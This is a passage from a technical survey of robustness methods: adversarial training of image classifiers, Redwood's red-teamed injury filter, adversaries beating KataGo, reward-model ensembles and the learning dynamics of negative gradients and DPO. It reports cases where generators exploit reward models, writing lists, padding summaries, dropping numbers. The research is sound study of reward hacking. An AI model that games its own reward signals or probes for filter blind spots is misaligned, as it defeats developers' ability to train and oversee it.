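Hein and colleagues then tried two kinds of negative example. In one method, they filled half of each training batch with random noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. In the other, they first searched near each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, and trained on that point instead. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, which cannot fall below 10% with ten classes.

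| Negative examples in training | CIFAR-10 test photos | Random noise | Noise altered by search | Photos of other objects (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 76.4% |
| random noise | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 76.1% |
| worst points near the noise | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 76.4% |

Training on random noise made the network completely unsure about random noise, but a search near that noise still found images that the network classified with 98.5% confidence. Training on the worst points the search found prevented nearly all of these failures, even though the search ran for 200 steps in the final test and only 40 in training. An adversary can therefore fail to find more failures, at least when it must stay within a fixed distance of the kind of noise the network trained on.

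Outside that space, the negative examples had much less effect. Confidence on photographs of other objects didn't change. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment, networks trained on the worst points still reached 99.9% confidence, although CIFAR-10 noise now typically had to be scaled by a factor of 45. On a set of house-number photographs, confidence was still above 95% for half of the scaled images after their pixels were returned to the permitted range.

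The space the adversary can search also matters when comparing the two papers' results for digits. On MNIST, training on random noise alone kept Hein and colleagues' network to an average confidence of 10.2% on noise the adversary had altered, while Nguyen and colleagues' networks kept failing after fourteen retrainings. But Hein and colleagues' adversary could only alter a noise image slightly, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search could produce any pattern.

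### Outliers that nobody searched for

Negative examples can also come from ordinary data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, wanted classifiers to notice when an image belonged to none of their classes. They took trained classifiers and continued the training with a large, varied collection of real images from elsewhere. The loss was

L = −log p(correct class | familiar image) − (λ/k) Σⱼ log p(class j | outlier)

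where k is the number of classes and λ, which they set to 0.5 for images, controls the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the network gives all k classes the same probability. Like Hein and colleagues' loss, it tells the network exactly what to do with a negative example, so the freed probability can't all go to one wrong class.

They tested the classifiers on types of outlier that the training hadn't included, and measured how many familiar images set off a false alarm when the detector was strict enough to catch 95% of the outliers. Averaged over the test sets, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 66.3% to 14.0% for a classifier of 200 kinds of object, and from 62.7% to 38.5% for one with 100 classes. Text classifiers also improved after training on sentences from Wikipedia. A classifier of house numbers that had seen only photographs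 of natural scenes as outliers became better at flagging emojis. The researchers describe this as learning "a more conservative concept" of what belongs, which is the aim Yudkowsky set for the burrito machine.

The choice of negative examples made a large difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of ordinary images as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. They also compared their method with an earlier one, in which a second network generates synthetic outliers near the borders between classes. The false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 was 32.3% without synthetic outliers, 37.3% with them, and 11.8% after further training on real outliers.

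The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Training with 50,000 of the 80 million available images worked almost as well as training with many more. But a CIFAR-10 classifier scored only 78.5 out of 100 on a detection measure when the outliers came from ten classes of object, against 85.1 for thirty classes and 85.3 for fifty. The outliers also had to resemble the familiar data to some extent. In the text experiments, detection was much weaker without preprocessing to make the two more similar, and the paper warns that a network may otherwise learn an easy cue for spotting the outliers. The ImageNet network's reliance on style was probably an example of this.

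These results are the best evidence in this group that a network can generalise from negative examples to failures of a different kind. They don't show that the network would withstand an adversary, because the test outliers were ordinary images that nobody had optimised against the finished detector. Hein and colleagues regard outlier exposure as similar to their own training on random noise, which worked well until somebody searched near the noise images for failures. Real photographs are much more varied than noise, so training on them may leave fewer failures to find, but a low false alarm rate on emojis doesn't show whether it does.

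### Filtering injuries out of stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied adversarial training to language, with people as the adversaries. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence extracts from fan fiction, and used a classifier to filter out continuations that introduced a physical injury. They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a retrospective from the same year, Ziegler wrote that the team originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious continuation.

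The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled extracts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which added 1,492 examples to the training data. In the second, a language model paraphrased these passages, and the team added the 12,514 versions that the classifier scored as safe. In the third, contractors added 4,904 more examples using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary extracts, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

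Retraining roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without it, they averaged 20 and 44 minutes. The 44-minute estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

The failures that remained also seemed milder, though this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier, made without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. In the worst sampled example that fooled the first classifier, a character has lost a hand. The worst one that fooled the last classifier only implies that somebody's father has died. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, using different strategies from the contractors, they could still find passages with direct injuries. The 26 minutes therefore measure how hard the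 classifier was for these contractors to fool with this tool, and a better adversary might need less time.

Retraining had no measurable effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary text. Among 100,033 fresh extracts, 2,447 were injurious, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of them. With so few errors, the test could hardly have shown an improvement, but it does show that the adversarial examples did not make performance worse.

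Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The filter rejected any continuation with a score above about 0.002, and so discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones. Since a story can continue in many ways, the model could generate another continuation, and human raters found the filtered text about as good as the unfiltered text. A threshold this strict might not be practical for a task with few acceptable answers.

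Ziegler and colleagues also ran the passages that had fooled the last classifier through the earlier ones. The passages fooled those nearly as well, which suggests that most of these weaknesses had existed from the start and were not created by retraining. Retraining had removed some failures and left others, which the contractors needed more time to find. This result is more encouraging than the digit experiment's, but the classifier was still far from free of failures.

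### Would a more capable system resist?

The injury classifier was small, with 304 million weights, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited ability. They expected a larger model to do substantially better but to remain in much the same situation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, was more pessimistic. Its authors knew of no learned system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

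According to the essay, this also matters when no malicious person is involved, because a generator trained on a reward model's scores becomes an adversary of that model. The generator learns to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs that the reward model overrates by mistake. The essay gives a 20% probability that anyone would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transformed the world, and stresses that the number is subjective.

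The board game Go let researchers study vulnerability separately from lack of skill, because the open-source program KataGo plays it far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays better the more it searches. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. Tony Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The researchers call this exploit a cyclic attack.

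Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether KataGo could learn to resist adversarial attacks. They expected Go to be an unusually favourable case because the rules limit the moves an adversary can make, the program's only purpose is to beat opponents, and people can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developer had already been training the program against this weakness since December 2022, by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions that contained it. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the new version, it won up to 92% of games. The extra training used 8% as much compute as the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated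 attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to the training. A further variant of the cyclic attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of Go

Tseng and colleagues then ran their own full loop of nine rounds, with many more adversarial games. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, which was its opponent in 18% of the practice games. They then trained the adversary until it could beat the new KataGo or had used up its allotted computing power.

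The outcome was similar to that of the digit experiment. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had practised on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The final version still lost 42% of its games to the ninth adversary at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took only 26% as much computing power as training KataGo.

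A fresh adversary gives a fairer test, because it hasn't spent nine rounds adapting to the same opponent. Tseng and colleagues trained one from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. So training on nine rounds of failures gave KataGo some protection, mainly when it had time to search.

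Nearly all the new adversaries used variants of the same cyclic attack, with rings that differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. To a person, these differences are subtle and don't make the attack any harder to defend against. For KataGo, they were apparently large enough that a defence against one variant didn't reliably work against the next. The failures had an obvious common property and the training data contained many examples of it, but the network still didn't learn the general rule, which a novice can pick up from an explanation.

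KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's design might cause the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits. They concluded that convolution wasn't the cause and considered training only by self-play a likely remaining candidate. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spots as the program, so it doesn't exploit them.

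Tseng and colleagues thought adversarial training might still work, because a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the possibilities. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. But training the adversaries had taken 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which made such a collection hard to assemble. They proposed looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power, and for defences that keep updating while an adversary is still learning.

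## Do ensembles catch the failures that one network misses?

A developer can train several networks and combine their scores instead of retraining one network on its failures. The group is called an ensemble, and each network in it is a member. Suppose an adversary's image has a 10% chance of fooling each of three members. If the members err independently, the chance that it fools all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and nobody has to anticipate the image or label it. If they make the same mistakes, the chance stays near 10%, and the two extra networks add almost nothing.

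### How much averaging removes

Let each of M members give a score with an error of variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the summed errors has M terms of size s² and M(M − 1) terms of size r·s². Dividing by M² gives

variance of the mean error = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M

Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. The table shows how much of a single member's error variance remains.

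| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 73% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% | 91% |
| no limit | 0% | 60% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.6, three members leave 73% of the variance, and no number of members can bring it below 60%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same formula as an effective number of independent members, M / (1 + (M − 1)r). At r = 0.6, three members are equivalent to 1.36 independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to 1.67. When they measured panels of four reward models, the effective number was about 1.5. The true number may be higher, because they had to measure the errors against another reward model. Any mistake in that model looks like a mistake shared by all four.

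An adversary searches for large errors. Afrin and Shihab studied a search in which a generator writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. If the ensemble's errors follow a bell curve with variance v, it overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. With 100 answers, this bound is lower for three members whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 than for one member. But the three-member bound rises to the single member's 100-answer level when the search covers about 530 answers, and the bound for an unlimited ensemble reaches that level at about 2,150. A longer search can therefore cancel the ensemble's benefit.

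### Images that fool several networks

Two networks trained separately can make many of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pattern images to fool one network, then showed them to a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The second network gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the digit images. Random guesses would match about 0.1% of the time for ImageNet and 10% for digits.

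Confident agreement was less common. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the digit images. When the labels matched, the network used to evolve the image was nearly always more confident. The evolved images apparently reflected some features that both networks associated with a class and some quirks of a single network.

Networks of different designs agreed less. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a more accurate ImageNet network, to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved to fool AlexNet. An ensemble of different designs could therefore catch most of these images, because its members would disagree about them. But each image was evolved to fool only one network, and an adversary facing an ensemble can search for images that fool every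 member at once.

Nguyen and colleagues ran that search against three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a slight variant of AlexNet. Each image's score was the average of the three networks' confidences. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. For the average to reach 90%, each network's confidence must be at least 70%, so these images fooled all three. The median score across classes was 65.2%.

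Against AlexNet alone, the median had been 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The ensemble therefore seems to have made the search harder, but the comparison is rough because that search ran for a thousand fewer generations and involved different networks. The median is also hard to interpret because each score is an average across three networks. An average of 66.7% could mean that AlexNet and CaffeNet were certain of a class and GoogLeNet gave it no probability, or that all three were two-thirds sure. In the first case, a developer who used the lowest score instead of the average would have caught the image.

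Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested an ensemble against a different attack. They started from a genuine image x and moved every pixel by a fixed small amount ε, in whichever direction raised the network's loss L:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 for MNIST digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. People could still read the altered digits, but a single network misclassified 89.4% of them. They then trained twelve networks of the same type from different random seeds and combined them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. Adding eleven networks that the attack did not target therefore barely changed the result. Training on altered digits helped far more here, cutting the error rate for this type of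 network to 17.9%.

### Why separately trained networks fail together

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the shared errors to the fact that each logit is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n. For example, with 784 pixels, an ε of 0.25 and an average magnitude of 0.05, the logit rises by 9.8. That is enough to overturn a confident classification, although no single pixel has changed much.

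An alteration of this kind works on any network whose weights point in a broadly similar direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, even when they learn from different subsets of the data. Using different random seeds does little to prevent this.

They tested the explanation by giving two simpler models digits that had been altered to fool a deep network. When a linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which compares inputs with stored points, the figure was 54.3%. An ensemble member that works on a different principle therefore shares fewer errors, as the argument for ensembles requires.

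But such members are hard to obtain. The radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of digits altered to fool it, with an average confidence of only 1.2% on its mistakes, but networks of this type generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper versions, and every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

### Combining reward models

Reward models also have an adversary, the generator trained on their scores. When the generator exploits a reward model's mistakes, its scores keep rising while the true quality of its outputs falls, which is called overoptimisation. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if, when one member overrates an answer, the others score it accurately.

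Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_M:

- the mean, (1/M) Σᵢ Rᵢ
- the minimum, minᵢ Rᵢ
- the mean less a penalty for disagreement, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Here is how they work on three invented answers, with λ set to 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
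|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| bad, fools two members | 2.0, 1.8, −1.0 | 0.93 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| bad, fools all members | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.90 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools two members above the sound answer, because two large overestimates outweigh one correct rejection. The minimum and the penalty both rank the sound answer higher. None of these rules helps when an answer fools every member.

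A reward model's usual loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a question doesn't change its loss. One member's 2 could be another's 12, and the minimum would then come from whichever member's scores happened to be lowest overall. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

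Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five of the smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

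In one set of tests, the generator wrote up to 12,500 answers to a question and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. Ensembles improved the true score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and penalty methods showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum score or penalising disagreement reduced it, but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for drifting from the generator's starting point. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably held back performance. In training with noisy labels, disagreement between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the generator was trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the disagreement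 penalty. This suggests that the mean let the generator move towards answers that some members overrated. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

These are the most favourable results for ensembles, but the artificial set-up may have contributed to them. Labels flipped at random have no pattern for all five members to learn, whereas human preferences can contain consistent biases that all of them could learn.

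### Failures that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and worked harder to make the ensemble members different. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more once a generator had been optimised against one of them. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

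Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. In one test, reward models picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary output from the generator. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors it shared with them. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, as the judge, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

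How the members were combined mattered less than which members were chosen. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and that taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead favors the minimum, arguing that it is simpler and better suited to reducing uncertainty.

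Even the ensembles with separate pretraining rewarded some obvious failures:

- A chat assistant began to write lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training the share rose to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members on their own.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.
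- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the border between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimisation moves the generator's outputs into that region.

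Separate pretraining also takes a lot of computing power, so most later work has looked for ways to use less. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles made by fine-tuning one model take extra memory and computing power. *Scalable Ensembling* proposes a shared network with several small output layers, one for each member. But members that share more weights are likely to share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with separately trained adapters (small sets of added weights) resisted overoptimisation better than members that differed only in their output layer.

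### Panels of different models

By 2026, developers could build an ensemble from models that different companies had pretrained on different data, which should make their errors less correlated than changing only the random seed does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, as evaluators. A generator solved grade-school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that the four models gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate the solution. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. With further training, the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This wasn't the hardest ensemble to fool, because one of the four evaluators was the generator itself and averaging is the least cautious way to combine scores.

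A vote among models shows the same limit without any optimisation. In the legal knowledge test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. But these models' errors were far from independent, since on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

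Afrin and Shihab found that ensembles help a little. They had a small generator write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics test problems and compared every possible panel of five reward models. Panels of five overrated the chosen answer less than single reward models did and chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often. The average of all five picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, although the generator had written at least one for about 37%. None of the five alternative rules they tried, including the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on measured correlations, chose correct answers reliably more often than the plain mean. Few of the generator's answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

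Ensembles now also have theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward, training a generator on it also improves the true reward, and it derives how fast an average of reward models converges as members are added. The theorem treats the members as random draws, such as repeated training runs, so their average approaches the average of all possible draws. Errors particular to one run average out, but any mistake that every run makes remains, which is the r·s² term again. Work since 2023 has added more varied panels and better theory, but it hasn't overturned the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it.

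### Sending disagreements to a person

A developer can also use disagreement among members to choose which outputs to label. Labels are expensive, and the system would learn little from most of them. If half the members accept an output and half reject it, either label shows that half of them are wrong, which provides about one bit of information. If all the members agree and are right, the label adds nothing.

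Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a system to recognise when its training data leave the right answer open and to ask a person in those cases. Their example is a parable about a network that had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A better system would notice that "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit the data, find a bright picture of an American tank, and ask for its label, which would settle which of the two was meant.

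Taylor and colleagues discuss a formal version called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. When a new input arrives, it answers only if all the remaining hypotheses agree closely enough. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and receives a label. It fails if any answer is off by more than a set margin. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them is correct, and the labels contain no errors. The learner requests a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label eliminates at least one of them. It therefore requests at most 999 labels and never gives a wrong answer.

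This guarantee would be very useful for avoiding dangerous failures, but it holds only if the correct hypothesis is on the list. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same agenda, calls this one of the main problems with the method, because the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis a learner can hold. If every hypothesis on the list classifies tanks by brightness, they all give the same wrong answer for the bright American tank, and the learner confidently gives that answer without asking. Efficient methods also exist only for simple cases, such as short lists of hypotheses or linear rules with few variables.

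The members of an ensemble are a small sample of hypotheses, and the same thing happens when they share an error. If the members have no separate offsets, the expected variance of their scores around the mean is

expected disagreement = (1 − r)·s²·(M − 1)/M

If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation r, the expected disagreement (the variance of the members' outputs around their average) and the variance of the average's error add up to exactly s². With three members at r = 0.6, about 27% of the error variance shows up as disagreement and 73% remains in the average. At r = 0.9, only 7% shows up as disagreement. Members that share more of their errors agree more, so their average looks more reliable even though more of the error remains in it.

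Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the reward models' scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three reward models all score lists one point higher than other answers. Lists may really be one point better, or all three models may overrate them by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is too. Only outside evidence, such as a human label or an exact check of the answer, can distinguish the two cases.

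Experiments with language models have been discouraging too. In a 2022 study cited by Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used ensemble disagreement to choose training data for reward models and did no better than with random choices. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Afrin and Shihab trained a generator on pairs chosen by disagreement, but their trial was too small to show a benefit or rule one out.

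To find shared errors, a developer therefore has to label some outputs that every member scores highly. After reinforcement learning, a random sample of the highest-scoring answers would have revealed the assistant's lists, while a search for disagreement could have missed them. Having another model do the labeling instead of a person is risky, because its errors are hard to distinguish from errors the whole ensemble shares. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

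## What happens in a language model when a wrong answer is pushed down?

The most direct way to train a generator on a labelled failure is to lower the probability of that failure. The label doesn't specify which tokens should gain the freed probability, but softmax gives more of it to those that were already likely.

### One gradient step on four tokens

Take a single position in a text, and suppose for now that training can adjust the logits directly. The log-probability of token y is

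log p_y = z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising z_y a little raises the first term by the same amount and the second by p_y times that amount, so log p_y rises at a rate of 1 − p_y. Raising the logit of another token j affects only the second term, so log p_y falls at a rate of p_j. A gradient step that lowers log p_y reverses both signs:

z_y ← z_y − η(1 − p_y)

z_j ← z_j + η p_j, for every other token j

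With a step size η of 1, the failure's logit falls by 1 − p_y, and every other token's logit rises by that token's probability.

Suppose four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A step size of 1 is much larger than developers normally use, but it makes the effect easy to see. Penalising D changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.087 and 0.008. Dividing these by their total, 1.748, gives the new probabilities.

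| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After penalising D | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| After penalising B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After penalising A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When the step penalises D, B's logit rises but its probability falls, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and A's logit rises three and a half times as much as B's. A's probability rises by about 0.106. Only 0.016 of this comes from D, and the rest comes from B and C, which the step did not penalise.

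If B is the right answer, training against D, a mistake the model made one time in fifty, has made it worse at the question. Two more steps against D would leave A at about 0.95 and B at 0.04. Smaller steps move the probabilities in the same direction, but more slowly.

Penalising A works much better. The dominant token is now the one whose logit falls, so all the others gain, and B gains most.

An ideal learner would gain only 0.03 bits of information from ruling out D, and would leave the other tokens with probabilities of 0.71, 0.20 and 0.08. The gradient step makes a much larger change, most of which the label doesn't justify.

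### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that in a simple softmax classifier, a negative gradient always lowers the probability of the penalised option and raises that of the most probable alternative. This is because the most probable alternative gets the largest increase in its logit, as in the four-token example, so no other option's probability can grow by a larger factor.

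The probabilities of the remaining options may rise or fall. They fall most when one option already dominates, as often happens in a pretrained language model, and the penalised option was already improbable. In a doctoral thesis that develops the same analysis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent". On this view, the fall results from how developers apply the penalty, and penalising a likely mistake needn't cause it.

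Real training adjusts shared weights rather than separate logits, so a step on one example also affects others. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one small step as a product of three factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η · A · K · G

G is the push the training example exerts on its own logits. K measures how strongly the shared weights carry that push to the example being observed. A converts the resulting changes in logits into changes in log-probability. When a network learns that an image shows a 4, for example, it also becomes more likely to call a similar-looking 9 a 4. A negative gradient spreads the same way, so pushing down one answer also tends to push down its paraphrases. This is useful when the paraphrases are also wrong, but some right answers may be just as similar to the answer being pushed down.

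### A penalty that weakens as the failure becomes rare

The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues, by contrast, has no upper limit. It is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the unwanted token, so it is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 at 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999. As the model becomes certain of the token, 1 − p approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit.

The pull on the logits, however, is limited. At p = 0.99, the loss changes 100 times as fast as the probability does, but the probability changes only 0.0099 times as fast as the logit. In general these two rates are 1/(1 − p) and p(1 − p), and their product is p. For an unwanted token c, the step is therefore

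z_c ← z_c − η p_c

z_j ← z_j + η p_c p_j / (1 − p_c), for every other token j

This pull is strong when the wrong answer is probable and weak when it is improbable, the opposite of a plain negative gradient. With a step size of 1, penalising D now moves the four probabilities only to 0.703, 0.199, 0.079 and 0.019. B still loses a little, but the squeezing is hardly noticeable. Penalising A moves them to 0.44, 0.41, 0.12 and 0.03.

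The two losses also differ in whether they have a minimum. A plain negative gradient minimises log p, which has no lower limit, so further training keeps pushing the wrong answer's probability p down. The unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero.

When a developer penalises every token of a wrong answer, the penalty acts most strongly on the tokens the model is most confident in, which can include words that the right answer also needs. Suppose the right answer is "The answer is table salt" and the wrong one is "The answer is salt water". If the model gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.99 and then gives "salt" a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 4.6 for each shared word and 0.58 for "salt", the word where the answers diverge. The pull on the logits is 0.99 for each shared word and 0.44 for "salt".

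Welleck and colleagues avoided much of this problem because they targeted repetition, which a program can locate token by token. When their ordinary model always wrote its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. During training on existing text, they never penalised the token that came next, and they also used the usual loss to make that token more likely. Penalising repeats in the model's own continuations reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates.

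The added positive term also shifts the freed probability toward the correct token. When the two terms have equal weight and the unwanted token has a probability below one half, only the correct token's logit rises. Most wrong answers are harder to handle, because a label on the whole answer doesn't identify the token where the answer went wrong.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO also combines a push down with a push up, but it applies them to whole answers. A developer supplies a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

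L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The formula is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward, so a developer can train the generator on preferences without first training a separate reward model.

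The loss depends only on how the ratio between the two answers' probabilities changes. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.10. In one outcome, the preferred answer rises to 0.50 and the rejected one falls to 0.01. In another, the preferred answer falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The ratio grows fiftyfold in both cases, so with β set to 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 in both. But in the second outcome, the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer, and the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 0.80 to 0.95.

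Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### How a preference for "No" can produce "Yes"

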